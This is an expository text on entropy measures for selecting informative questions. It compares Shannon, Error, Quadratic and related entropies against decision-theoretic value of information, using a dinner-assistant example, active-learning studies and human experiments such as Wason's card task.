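Crupi and colleagues found this example while searching for cases where two entropies rank two questions in opposite orders. They compared seven measures, the first four being Shannon, Hartley, Quadratic and Error entropy. The fifth, Origin entropy, has order and degree 0 and equals the number of hypotheses still possible minus one. The sixth, Non-Certainty entropy, is the Tsallis entropy of degree 30, which hardly falls until one hypothesis is almost certain. The seventh has order 20 and degree 0, and they call it Non-Concave because it can give useful questions negative scores.

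Each case had three hypotheses and two yes-or-no questions. Since the entropies have different scales, the researchers measured disagreement in three steps:

1. **Normalization.** They divided each score by the score of a question that fully settles the matter when all three hypotheses are equally likely. This divisor is 1.099 for Shannon entropy and 0.667 for Error entropy.
2. **Preference strength.** For each entropy, they subtracted one question's normalized score from the other's. For E minus F, this gives −0.179 with Shannon entropy and +0.225 with Error entropy.
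3. **Disagreement strength.** If the two entropies ranked the questions in opposite ways, they took the geometric mean of the two preference strengths, ignoring the signs. Otherwise the disagreement was zero. For E and F it is 0.20.

The geometric mean is large only if each measure gives the questions clearly different scores. If one measure scores them almost equally, the disagreement is weak, however clearly the other measure ranks them.

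The researchers generated some priors and answer probabilities at random and used optimization to find others. For every pair of the seven measures, they found at least one moderate or strong disagreement. These are the cases involving Shannon entropy:

| Compared with Shannon | Disagreement strength | Higher-scoring question under Shannon | Higher-scoring question under the other entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
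| Origin | 0.56 | Raises one of two nearly tied hypotheses to 0.998 | Eliminates one hypothesis, almost always one that had a probability of 0.001 |
| Hartley | 0.48 | Same as for Origin | Same as for Origin |
| Non-Certainty | 0.30 | Always raises one hypothesis to 0.899 | Gives certainty 45% of the time and otherwise leaves all three in contention |
| Non-Concave | 0.26 | Gives certainty 49% of the time and otherwise leaves a three-way tie | Is irrelevant |
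| Error | 0.20 | Eliminates one of the two less likely hypotheses (F) | Always raises one hypothesis to 0.65 (E) |
| Quadratic | 0.09 | Eliminates one of the two less likely hypotheses | Always raises one hypothesis to 0.72 |

The measures disagree most when one of them counts hypotheses without regard to their probabilities, as Origin and Hartley entropy do. Using either of these, the assistant would pass up a question that almost settles which hypothesis is true and ask one that usually only rules out a hypothesis it already gave a one-in-a-thousand chance.

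The disagreement with Quadratic entropy is much weaker, and the case closely resembles E and F. The prior is 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36, and the question like E is slightly more informative, raising one hypothesis to 0.72 instead of 0.65. This puts it ahead under Quadratic entropy but not under Shannon. The small gap fits experience with decision trees, which classify data through a series of questions and perform about equally well with any of the common entropies.

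These numbers show how far two measures can diverge, but not how often they do. The researchers looked for extreme cases and adjusted some slightly to make them easier to follow. They note that their search may have missed stronger disagreements.

Another of their cases compares a cautious question with a gamble, given three hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The cautious question always eliminates one of the two less likely hypotheses. The gamble gives certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves a three-way tie. The cautious question scores higher under Shannon entropy (0.347 to 0.216), the gamble scores higher under Non-Certainty entropy, and both score exactly 0.125 under Quadratic entropy. How much a measure rewards such gambles depends partly on its degree, and a simple guessing game isolates that effect.

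### A guessing game in which only the degree matters

In the Person Game, a variant of Twenty Questions, a player sees n faces and asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the person have a beard?", to work out which face the game picked at random. The dinner assistant could have a similar task with 20 dishes, one of which the user has in mind. "Does it contain meat?" might split the dishes into two groups of 10, while "Is it the lasagne?" separates one dish from the other 19.

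All the dishes are equally likely at the start, and those that remain are still equally likely after an error-free answer. The effective number of hypotheses is then just the number of dishes left, whatever the order, so only the degree can affect a question's score. With m dishes left, the entropy at degree t is

L(m) = (1 − m^(1 − t))/(t − 1)

or ln m when t is 1. If k of the n dishes would get a "yes", the question's score is

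L(n) − (k/n) × L(k) − ((n − k)/n) × L(n − k)

With q for the fraction k/n, this simplifies to

score = [n^(1 − t)/(t − 1)] × [q^(2 − t) + (1 − q)^(2 − t) − 1]

The table shows the result for 20 dishes.

| Degree | 10:10 split | 1:19 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| 1.5 | 0.185 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

Crupi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The second derivative of the score with respect to q is

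n^(1 − t) × (t − 2) × [q^(−t) + (1 − q)^(−t)]

Its sign depends only on whether the degree is above or below 2. Below 2, the curve peaks at an even split. Above 2, an even split is the worst choice, and asking about one dish at a time is the best. At exactly 2, every question whose answer is not already known scores 1/n, which is why asking the colour of a playing card and asking "Is it the ace of spades?" tied in the earlier example.

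A 10:10 split and a 1:19 split of 20 dishes tie under error entropy, which has degree 2, because both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/20 to 1/10. After a 10:10 split, the assistant guesses among 10 dishes. After a 1:19 split, there is a 1/20 chance that the dish is already identified and a 19/20 chance that the assistant has to guess among 19, which adds up to 1/10. Each possible answer lets the assistant name one dish correctly, so any question with two possible answers doubles its chance of being right.

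If the assistant can ask two questions before guessing, splitting the dishes evenly works better than asking about them individually, despite the tie. Two even splits leave five dishes, so its guess is right with probability 0.20, compared with 0.15 after asking about two individual dishes. If it continues until it is certain, splitting as evenly as possible takes 4.4 questions on average, while asking about the dishes one by one takes 10.45. A greedy assistant at degree 2 has no reason to choose the faster method, and at degree 3 it would choose the slower one.

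Nelson and colleagues consider this indifference a limitation of probability gain (the expected reduction in Error entropy) as a model of human questioning, because people playing such games tend to choose nearly even splits. A degree only slightly below 2 breaks the tie. For example, the Arimoto entropy of order 10 has degree 1.9 and gives the even split a score of 0.065 and the 1:19 split a score of 0.055.

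### Order-0 measures and mistaken answers

The guessing game assumes that every answer is correct, which is rarely true when an assistant is learning preferences. To see how much this assumption matters for question F, suppose users who care most about health or novelty sometimes answer it wrongly, while users who care most about speed give each answer with the same probability as before. The table shows how F's score changes, with E's score for comparison.

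| Entropy | F, no errors | F, 1% errors | F, 5% errors | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (order 0, degree 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order 0.1, degree 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.033 |
| Shannon | 0.327 | 0.300 | 0.231 | 0.130 |
| Quadratic | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.092 | 0.099 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |

Without errors, F always eliminates one hypothesis, so it scores 1 under Origin entropy. With any error rate above zero, even one in a million, F eliminates nothing and scores zero. Every other question with fallible answers also scores zero, as comparisons did under Hartley entropy, so an assistant that stops when no question has any value will ask none.

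Crupi and colleagues found the same collapse in a model of a well-known reasoning experiment, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule allows no exceptions, two of the cards could refute it, with Origin scores of 0.527 and 0.159. If the rule allows even rare exceptions, no card can refute it and all four score zero. A strict version of Non-Certainty entropy, which counts only complete certainty, would fail similarly because a fallible answer never makes anything completely certain.

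They suggest avoiding the jump by using an order and degree of 0.1 instead of 0. F then keeps a positive score, but an error rate of 1% cuts that score by 72%, compared with 8% under Shannon entropy. Very low orders therefore make a question's value depend heavily on how often the designer assumes people make mistakes, and designers can seldom estimate that rate so precisely.

Errors can also reverse a close ranking under other entropies. With Quadratic entropy, F ranks above E when there are no errors, but below E when the error rate is 5%.

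### How Error entropy stalls

Error entropy fails differently, by giving no value to a question that cannot change the best guess. Crupi and colleagues discuss a fictitious medical example from a 1988 study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey. Three diseases have probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. A test has a 32% chance of confirming the first disease for certain. Otherwise, it lowers that disease's probability to 0.47, which still leaves it the most likely. The test scores zero under Error entropy, the same as an irrelevant test, but 0.18 under Shannon entropy.

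If the doctor must make a diagnosis immediately after the test, zero is the right score, because the diagnosis will be the same whatever the result. But zero can be too low when there is time for more tests, because several results together can change a diagnosis that none of them could change alone.

For example, suppose the dinner assistant has narrowed the user's priority to speed, with probability 0.70, or health, with probability 0.30. It can ask the user to compare pairs of dishes, and each answer matches the user's true preference with probability 0.65. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a utility gap of 0.62. One answer in favour of health raises its probability only to 0.44, which doesn't change the best guess, so every comparison scores zero. Two answers in favour of health would raise its probability to 0.60 and change the guess. Asking two questions lowers the chance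 of error from 0.30 to 0.26 on average, and asking ten lowers it to 0.14. But a greedy assistant that stops when no question has a positive score asks no questions at all.

With two hypotheses and answers that are equally reliable for both, a question scores zero under Error entropy once the probability of the leading hypothesis reaches the reliability of a single answer. The earlier experiment in which people judged the same chatbot responses twice suggested a reliability of about 0.8. At that level, an assistant using Error entropy would stop learning once it was 80% confident, however many questions the user was willing to answer.

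In *Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier*, Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in systems that learn to classify items by asking for labels. These systems choose the label expected to reduce classification errors most. Each label's score is the expected reduction in Error entropy, averaged over the items to be classified. They call a system stuck when every available label scores zero but the system has not yet found the best classifier. A stuck system chooses labels at random.

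They trace the problem to the shape of the error function. As long as the best guess stays the same, the chance of error changes linearly with the probabilities. The posteriors average to the prior, so if no answer would change the best guess, the expected error after the answer equals the error before it. In their smallest example, a system has two possible models of two items and gives the first model a probability of 0.15. Its classifications would change only if that probability rose above 0.33. No single label can raise it above 0.26, but labels for both items together can raise it to 0.38.

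In a simulation averaged over 1,000 runs, choosing labels to reduce errors worked best at first, but became inefficient after about 100 labels because some runs got stuck. Expected information gain started slowly because it asked about items whose probabilities were very uncertain but whose classification was not in doubt. In a test with real data on people's level of knowledge, the error-based method got stuck and expected information gain also did poorly. The risk of getting stuck is a reason to avoid using Error entropy greedily, but Shannon entropy isn't necessarily the best replacement.

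Zhao and colleagues instead kept measuring error but changed the straight segments into curves. They start with K, the extra error expected because the system does not know which model is true, and replace it with (1 − cK) × K, where c is between 0 and 1. A label that cannot change a classification by itself then has a positive score if it could contribute to changing one later. Uncertainty that can never affect a classification still does not count. They prove that, with two classes and finite numbers of items and models, the system eventually finds the best classifier. With a smaller c, the measure stays closer to the original error and the system does well early on, but it may converge slowly. A companion paper, *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021), gets a similar guarantee by replacing the maximum in the error formula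 with a smooth approximation.

Measures that are already curved can also avoid the problem. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) proves convergence for methods that choose which labels to request using strictly proper scoring rules. These rules penalize forecasts, and a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they believe. The paper's two main examples use squared error and logarithmic error, which correspond to Quadratic and Shannon entropy.

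This matters more in some cases than in others. Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, ran 14 experiments with neural networks that classify images. They chose which images to label by how much the labels were expected to reduce either errors or logarithmic loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct class less probability. The logarithmic version did better in two experiments and tied in the other 12. On four of the seven datasets, however, the error version did about as well as random selection or significantly worse than the best methods. Mussmann and colleagues attribute this to the error version being sensitive only to images near the boundary between classes.

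The dinner assistant could replace Error entropy with the Arimoto entropy of order 10, which is close to it but curved throughout. In the example with 65% reliable answers, the next comparison would then score 0.003 instead of zero, so the assistant could start asking. But if it subtracted 0.01 per question on the same scale for the user's time, it would still stop at once, even though ten questions would reduce the chance of error by 0.16, more than the 0.10 subtracted for them.

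## Deriving the measure from the decision the answer serves

An assistant can subtract a charge for the user's time from a question's score only if the two are in the same units, and nobody experiences a bad dinner in bits. To get a score in the user's own terms, a designer can start from the decision. The designer lists what the assistant could do once it stops asking, and states a loss L(h, d) for each decision d when hypothesis h is true. The assistant can then work out the expected loss of each decision and choose the lowest. A question's value of information is the expected fall in that lowest loss:

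value of information = min over d of Σ p(h) L(h, d) − Σ P(a) × [min over d of Σ p(h | a) L(h, d)]

where a runs over the possible answers. This is the formula for expected entropy reduction, with the lowest expected loss in place of the entropy.

### Entropy as a lowest expected loss

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed concave functions as general measures of uncertainty in 1962. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that someone with those probabilities can attain. An entropy of this kind is always concave, and a free answer therefore never has negative expected value:

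1. The expected loss of a fixed decision is an average of its losses, weighted by the probabilities. If the probabilities are a mixture of two distributions, the expected loss is the same mixture of the two expected losses.
2. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two distributions is correct. An assistant that cannot see the coin must make one decision for both cases. Under each distribution, that decision costs at least as much as the best decision for that distribution.
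3. The lowest expected loss without seeing the coin is therefore at least the average of the two lowest losses, so this entropy is concave.
4. Hearing an answer is like seeing the coin, so on average the lowest expected loss cannot rise.

Getting an answer never makes the decision worse in expectation, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. This guarantee relies on the assistant's own probabilities, so it can fail if the assistant's model of the user's answers is wrong. It also counts only losses that come from the decision. Crupi and colleagues give the example of an abandoned lover who would rather not know whether the beloved is happy, because knowing would hurt.

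A single answer can still raise the entropy, as when it moves two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows how to value such an answer. Its value is the expected payoff of the decision that now looks best minus that of the decision that looked best before, both calculated with the new probabilities. This value is never negative, and its average over the answers equals the expected reduction in entropy. For Shannon entropy, the answer above is worth 0.45 bits, even though it raises the entropy by 0.50 bits.

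Their analysis rules out some tempting scores, including the distance that an answer moves the probabilities. If two hypotheses are equally likely, a question that reveals which is true moves each probability by 0.5. If a hint first moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, and the same question follows, each probability moves by 0.3 and then by another 0.32 on average, for a total of 0.62. This score therefore rates the same information higher when it arrives in two steps. Squared distance doesn't have this problem, because the average total is 0.25 either way.

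Three familiar entropies correspond to simple decisions:

| Entropy | Final decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Name one hypothesis | 0 if it is right, 1 if it is wrong |
| Quadratic | Report a probability q for each hypothesis | Brier score: the sum of squared gaps between the report and the truth |
| Shannon | Report a probability q for each hypothesis | Logarithmic score: ln(1/q) for the true hypothesis |

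The Brier score, where lower is better, compares the reported probabilities q with the truth, which counts as 1 for the correct hypothesis and 0 for the others. If the reporter believes the probabilities p, the expected score is (1 − Σ p²) + Σ (q − p)². The second term is zero when the report is honest (q = p), which leaves quadratic entropy. With the prior from questions E and F (0.50, 0.18 and 0.32), the expected score is 0.615 for an honest report and 1 for claiming certainty in the first hypothesis.

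Under the logarithmic score, an honest report has an average loss of 1.020, the prior's Shannon entropy. Claiming certainty has an infinite expected loss because the claim might be wrong. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision with finite losses yields Shannon entropy. To see why, suppose the worst mistake has a loss of 10 and the assistant's best guess is wrong with a small probability ε. Acting on that guess has an expected loss of at most 10ε. With two hypotheses, Shannon entropy is about ε × (1 + ln(1/ε)), which exceeds 10ε once ε is below about 1 in 8,000. A higher maximum loss only lowers the ε at which this happens. Cooking dinner resembles neither of the two activities for which Grünwald and Dawid say the logarithmic loss is clearly appropriate: coding, and Kelly gambling, in which a bettor divides a bankroll to maximize its long-run growth rate.

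### From an entropy back to a decision

Any concave entropy that equals zero under certainty is also the lowest expected loss in some decision problem. Grünwald and Dawid construct one in which the final decision is again to report probabilities. They draw the tangent to the entropy at the reported probabilities. If a hypothesis is true, the loss is the tangent's height at the point where that hypothesis has probability 1.

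For example, with two hypotheses, quadratic entropy is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. If the assistant reports p = 0.7, the entropy is 0.42. The tangent at that point has a height of 0.18 where the first hypothesis is certain and 0.98 where the second is, and these heights are the Brier scores for that report. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, so no report can have a lower expected loss than the honest one, whose expected loss equals the entropy.

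Frankel and Kamenica's theorem states that a measure of uncertainty corresponds to some decision if and only if it is concave and equals zero under certainty. In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023) give a counterexample to the "if" half when losses are finite, using a concave function of three probabilities. At some points where one probability is zero, decisions can come arbitrarily close to the required loss without reaching it. They repair the theorem by accepting a loss that decisions only approach and requiring that the function never jump upwards as the probabilities move away from a point. Allowing infinite losses, as Frankel and Kamenica do, also removes the counterexample.

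Hartley entropy also needs infinite losses. It fits an assistant whose final decision is to give a list of candidates, where the loss is the logarithm of the list's length if the list contains the truth and infinite if it doesn't. Such an assistant can never drop a hypothesis just because it is improbable, so answers that could be wrong have no value to it.

A non-concave entropy is not the lowest expected loss in any decision. This applies to Rényi entropy of order 2 for the 20 dishes, where it gave a useful question a score of −0.25.

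### When one mistake is worse than the others

Error, Quadratic and Shannon entropy all treat the hypotheses alike, so swapping the probabilities of two hypotheses never changes the score. In practice, some mistakes are often worse than others. Suppose we change the second hypothesis in the example of E and F to the user having a nut allergy, and keep all the probabilities the same. Question E still offers a quick, familiar dish or a slow, unfamiliar one. Question F becomes "Which matters more to you, avoiding nuts or trying something new?"

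The assistant can cook a quick dish, an unfamiliar dish or a safe dish without nuts. The quick and unfamiliar dishes each carry a loss of 10 if the user is allergic to nuts, and a loss of 1 if the user is not allergic but it is the wrong dish. The safe dish carries a loss of 1 if the user is not allergic and 0 if they are.

| Dish | Speed (0.50) | Allergy (0.18) | Novelty (0.32) | Expected loss |
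|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |

Before asking anything, the assistant should cook the safe dish, with an expected loss of 0.82. The answers change the expected losses as follows:

| Question and answer | Probability of answer | Speed, allergy, novelty | Quick | Unfamiliar | Safe | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
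| E: quick dish | 0.69 | 0.65, 0.18, 0.17 | 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| E: slow dish | 0.31 | 0.17, 0.18, 0.65 | 2.45 | 1.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| F: avoiding nuts | 0.36 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F: something new | 0.64 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The value of each question is then:

- E: 0.82 − (0.69 × 0.82 + 0.31 × 0.82) = 0
- F: 0.82 − (0.36 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.50) = 0.32

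Error entropy ranks them the other way, with 0.15 for E and 0 for F. The assistant learns a good deal about speed and novelty from E, but the chance of an allergy is left at 0.18, so it cooks the safe dish whatever the user says. All of F's value comes from the answer "something new", which rules out the allergy and lets the assistant switch from a dish that would now have a loss of 1 to one with an expected loss of 0.50. The user gives this answer 64% of the time, so F's value is 0.64 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.32.

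The ranking doesn't depend on the penalty for serving nuts to an allergic user being exactly 10. If the penalty were 1, as for any other mistake, the loss would be the right-or-wrong loss behind Error entropy. As the penalty rises from 1, F gains value, and it overtakes E when the penalty is about 1.83. F's value levels off at 0.32 once the penalty passes 2.78, and E's value is zero once the penalty reaches 3.61.

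F also scores higher under Shannon entropy, by 0.327 to 0.130. But these scores would be the same if the allergy were harmless, and F would then be useless to an assistant with time for only one question. Any measure that depends only on the probabilities gives each question the same score whether or not the allergy is harmless.

The loss in this example breaks a condition that Crupi and colleagues set for entropies, that no distribution may have higher entropy than the uniform one. If all three hypotheses are equally likely, the safe dish is clearly the best choice and has an expected loss of 0.67. The assistant is worst off when the chance of an allergy is 1 in 21 and speed and novelty are equally likely, because all three dishes then have an expected loss of 0.95. Grünwald and Dawid's broader definition of entropy includes such cases.

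### Entropy search with a task-specific loss

Perevalov and Grace (2018), in *Towards the full information chain theory*, object that classical information theory deals with the quantity of information and largely ignores its accuracy and its relevance to any problem. They propose choosing the questions that reduce expected loss most, while accounting for how hard each one is for the source to answer.

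*Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) turned the general idea into a working search method. In Bayesian optimization, a system searches for the best input to a function, such as the best recipe for a new material, when each evaluation is expensive. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible functions and uses it to choose where to measure next. Standard entropy search chooses the measurement expected to reduce Shannon entropy most, usually the entropy of the best input's location. The paper's method lets the user specify the final decision and its loss, then chooses the measurement with the highest value of information. If only one measurement remains, this choice is optimal for the stated loss.

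Several existing methods turn out to be special cases that differ only in the final decision:

- Entropy search ends with a report of probabilities for the quantity of interest, under the logarithmic score.
- Knowledge gradient ends with the choice of any input, and the loss is minus the function's value there.
- Expected improvement has the same loss but must choose an input that the system has already measured.

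A dinner assistant asks questions so that it can choose a good dish, which is much closer to the aim of knowledge gradient than to that of entropy search. Regret-based scoring of comparisons also focuses on the quality of the final choice.

The experiments covered three kinds of task for which the researchers knew of no specialised method. The first was to find several high-scoring points that are far apart, such as five US locations with high vaccination rates. The second was to map the regions where a function lies between given thresholds. The third was to find a series of points with specified values, such as locations with vaccination rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Neiswanger and colleagues compared their method with random search, knowledge gradient, and measuring wherever the prediction was most uncertain. For the threshold task, they also tested a standard method that measures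 points where it is least certain which side of the threshold the function is on.

The task-specific method did better than these alternatives, and maps of the measurements show why. On a test function with many peaks, it spread its measurements over five of them, whereas knowledge gradient took most of its measurements at the highest. In the threshold task, the task-specific method measured along the boundaries between regions. It needed only slightly more computation than knowledge gradient. On one test function, choosing a measurement took 6.9 seconds, against 6.6 for knowledge gradient and 0.5 for expected improvement.

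These results show that a system can search efficiently when the loss is stated, but the design of the comparison favours the new method. In two of the three tasks, the researchers judged every method by a loss that only theirs tried to reduce. The alternatives were general-purpose methods, and the main comparisons did not include Shannon-based entropy search. The "answers" were also numerical measurements of functions, not replies from people whose losses a designer has to guess.

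### The case for a general measure

When the designer doesn't know what the answers will be used for, Frankel and Kamenica's work suggests which general measure would be suitable if there are two hypotheses, such as allergic and not allergic. Suppose the later decision is whether to serve a normal dish or a safe one. The safe dish is better once the probability of an allergy passes some cutoff. If wrongly serving the normal dish is 10 times as bad as wrongly serving the safe one, the cutoff is 1/11. Other tasks have other cutoffs, and a question helps with a task only if some answer could move the probability across that task's cutoff.

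If every cutoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average loss from uncertainty is p(1 − p)/2, which is a quarter of Quadratic entropy. To get Shannon entropy, the designer would have to weight each cutoff r by 1/(r(1 − r)), so that a cutoff of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. These weights have an infinite total, so no probability distribution over cutoffs produces Shannon entropy. A designer who doesn't know how the answer will be used therefore has more reason to choose Quadratic entropy than Shannon. However, the calculation assumes that the losses from the two mistakes add up to the same amount in every task. A designer who expects many tasks where one mistake is much worse than the other, as with an allergy, has some reason to prefer Shannon.

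A related argument is that one user profile may be used for many tasks. The assistant that cooks dinner might also recommend recipes to read, where a mismatch means a loss of 1 whether or not the user is allergic. E is worth 0.15 for recommending recipes and nothing for cooking, while F is worth 0.32 for cooking and nothing for recommending. An assistant that scored questions only by tonight's dinner would never ask E. But if the designer can estimate how often each task will come up, the assistant can average each question's value across the tasks, weighted by frequency. F is then the better question if cooking makes up more than 32% of the tasks. A general measure is more attractive when the tasks are too numerous or unpredictable for such an estimate.

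Losses are also hard to state, which was part of Houlsby and colleagues' case for measuring information. The allergy example shows that rough figures can be enough, since F beats E whether an allergic reaction is twice as bad as a dull dinner or a thousand times as bad. Forgetting a loss is more dangerous, because if the designer never thought of allergies as special and gave every mistake a loss of 1, F would have no value and the assistant would not ask it. An assistant using Shannon entropy would still ask F and might discover the danger. This is a strong practical reason to keep a general measure at least as a check on a task-specific one, although it can reveal the allergy only if the allergy is among the hypotheses.

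The remaining argument concerns questions that are useful only in combination. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, adds that this depends on how one measures the amount, since one natural measure always gives diminishing returns and another almost never does.

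A greedy assistant with a task-specific loss can stall in the same way as one using Error entropy. Suppose it can serve only the normal dish or the safe one, and the normal dish suits everyone without an allergy. Answers are correct 65% of the time. One reassuring answer lowers the probability of an allergy from 0.18 to 0.106, which is still above the cutoff of 1/11, so the assistant would serve the safe dish whatever the first answer was. Two reassuring answers lower it to 0.060, below the cutoff. Asking both questions would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.126, but the assistant asks neither because the first scores zero on its own. Shannon entropy would give the first question a score of 0.027.

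Shannon entropy does not always solve this problem. Suppose that either the user or the user's sister is allergic, and the assistant is cooking for one of them. The assistant thinks each is equally likely to be the allergic one and, independently, equally likely to be tonight's diner. "Who is eating tonight?" and "Which of you is allergic?" each leave a 50% chance that the diner is allergic, but the two answers together settle it. If the assistant measures only its uncertainty about whether the diner is allergic, whichever question it asks first scores zero under every entropy. If it measures its uncertainty about the user's whole profile, including both facts, each question scores one bit, but so does a question about any other evenly balanced fact in the profile, even one unrelated to food.

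The assistant could instead calculate the value of information for sets of questions. With 20 candidate questions, there are 190 pairs to score, but 15,504 sets of five.

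## What experiments show about how people choose questions

People also have to choose questions without working through every combination of them, and psychologists have long studied how they do it. In most of the experiments, a participant chooses a test that might reveal which category something belongs to. Each choice is evidence about which measure of uncertainty, if any, the participant is trying to reduce. Crupi and colleagues compared several sets of results with the whole Sharma-Mittal family of entropies and suggest one that fits most of the results.

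### Wason's card task

In a task that Peter Wason introduced in 1966, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Wason's answer was E and 7, because only those two cards could refute the rule. But when Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater pooled published results in 1994, they found that 89% of participants turned over the E, 62% the 4, and only 25% the 7.

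Oaksford and Chater argued that these choices make sense if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger deck and compare two hypotheses: the rule holds, or letters and numbers are unrelated. Crupi and colleagues applied the entropy family to a version of this model in which the hypotheses are equally likely, 22% of cards have a vowel, and 27% have an even number. In this model, the 4 is informative even though it can't refute either hypothesis, because 81% of the cards with an even number have a vowel on the back if the rule holds, compared with 22% if letters and numbers are unrelated.

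| Card | Participants who turned it over | Shannon score (bits) | Chance of refuting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 89% | 0.53 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.12 | 11% |
| K | 16% | 0.06 | 0 |

Shannon entropy, Quadratic entropy, Error entropy and many other measures rank the cards in the same order as the participants did, so the task mainly rules out extreme measures. For example, Tsallis entropy of degree 20 ranks the 7 above the 4 because, of the two, only the 7 could show for certain whether the rule is true.

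If the rule allows no exceptions, measures of order 0 give Wason's answer, because only the E and the 7 could eliminate a hypothesis. They also rank the E above the 7, which Wason's logical analysis does not. Origin entropy scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 with Wason's answer and 0.63 with people's choices, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The match with Shannon entropy depends on assuming that vowels and even numbers are both fairly rare. If half the cards had vowels and 60% had even numbers, the 7 would score 0.31 bits and the 4 only 0.09, the reverse of the participants' ranking.

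### Learning about plankton by experience

For a sharper test, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, had a computer search for probabilities that would make rival measures disagree as strongly as possible, then taught those probabilities to students through practice. The students saw pictures of plankton, guessed which of two species each one belonged to, and found out at once whether they were right. Two features, such as the colours of the eye and the claw, gave clues to the species. The students practised until their guesses were nearly optimal, which took a median of 690 to 1,082 trials depending on the condition. Of the 129 students, 113 reached this level. The software then hid both features, and on each of 101 further trials the student could uncover only one before guessing.

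In one condition, 70% of the plankton belonged to species A. A yellow eye occurred in 24% of species B and never in A, while a dark claw occurred in 57% of A and never in B. Looking at the claw proves that the specimen is an A 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the two species almost equally likely. A is the best guess either way, so a student who looks at the claw is right 70% of the time, the same as without looking. Looking at the eye gives certainty only 7% of the time but raises the chance of a correct guess to 77%. The claw scores higher under Shannon entropy (0.280 bits to 0.135), and the eye scores higher under Error entropy. Of 28 students, 23 preferred the eye.

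The preference was also consistent, with the median student in this condition looking at the eye on 97% of trials. Habit is an unlikely explanation, because when two features were statistically identical, the median student looked at their favourite only 64% of the time. The results also suggest that students weren't simply looking at the feature whose frequency differs most between the species, because that feature was the claw.

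Crupi and colleagues later collected eight cases of this kind. Five come from the 2010 experiments, one from an unpublished study, and two from *Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012). The table compares the feature most participants preferred with the other one.

| Case | Participants preferring it | Correct guesses, preferred / other | Shannon score in bits, preferred / other |
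|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 of 28 | 77% / 70% | 0.135 / 0.280 |
| 2 | 23 of 28 | 79% / 70% | 0.166 / 0.280 |
| 3 | 28 of 29 | 95% / 70% | 0.618 / 0.280 |
| 4 | 8 of 9 | 75% / 70% | 0.082 / 0.280 |
| 5 | 14 of 20 | 78% / 70% | 0.127 / 0.280 |
| 6 | 14 of 20 | 85% / 70% | 0.277 / 0.280 |
| 7 | 12 of 20 | 64% / 56% | 0.050 / 0.112 |
| 8 | 15 of 19 | 82% / 64% | 0.316 / 0.225 |

Error entropy predicts the majority choice in all eight cases, while Shannon entropy predicts it in two. Nelson and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people seek probability gain, the expected reduction in Error entropy. Crupi and colleagues tested entropies with orders and degrees from 0 to 20 and found that many besides Error entropy match the choices well if their order is about 4 or more and their degree is close to 2.

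The eight cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. All eight compare a feature that helps the final guess with one that offers some chance of certainty but barely helps the guess, and in the first six this second feature has the same probabilities every time. The samples are also small. If people chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time, yet the analysis counts these majorities the same as 28 out of 29.

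Another of the 2010 experiments, which is not among the eight cases, adds some support for a high order. Students chose between two features that each raised the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 75%. The first scored 0.31 bits under Shannon entropy and the second 0.19, and only the first could give certainty. Because the features tied on accuracy, students who cared at all about Shannon information or certainty should have preferred the first, but only 12 of 22 did. An Arimoto entropy of order 10 predicts near-indifference, because its scores for the two features differ by less than 0.0001.

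### The same probabilities in words and numbers

After the plankton task, the students answered a questionnaire about classifying invisible aliens. It gave the probabilities they had just learned in the form of percentages, such as the percentage of each species that wears a hula hoop. Another 85 students brought each condition to 43 to 45 answers. In the first two conditions, only 27% and 30% preferred the feature that improved the guess, compared with 82% among students choosing from experience. A student's choice in one format did not predict their choice in the other.

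No entropy can explain this reversal, because the probabilities were the same in both formats.

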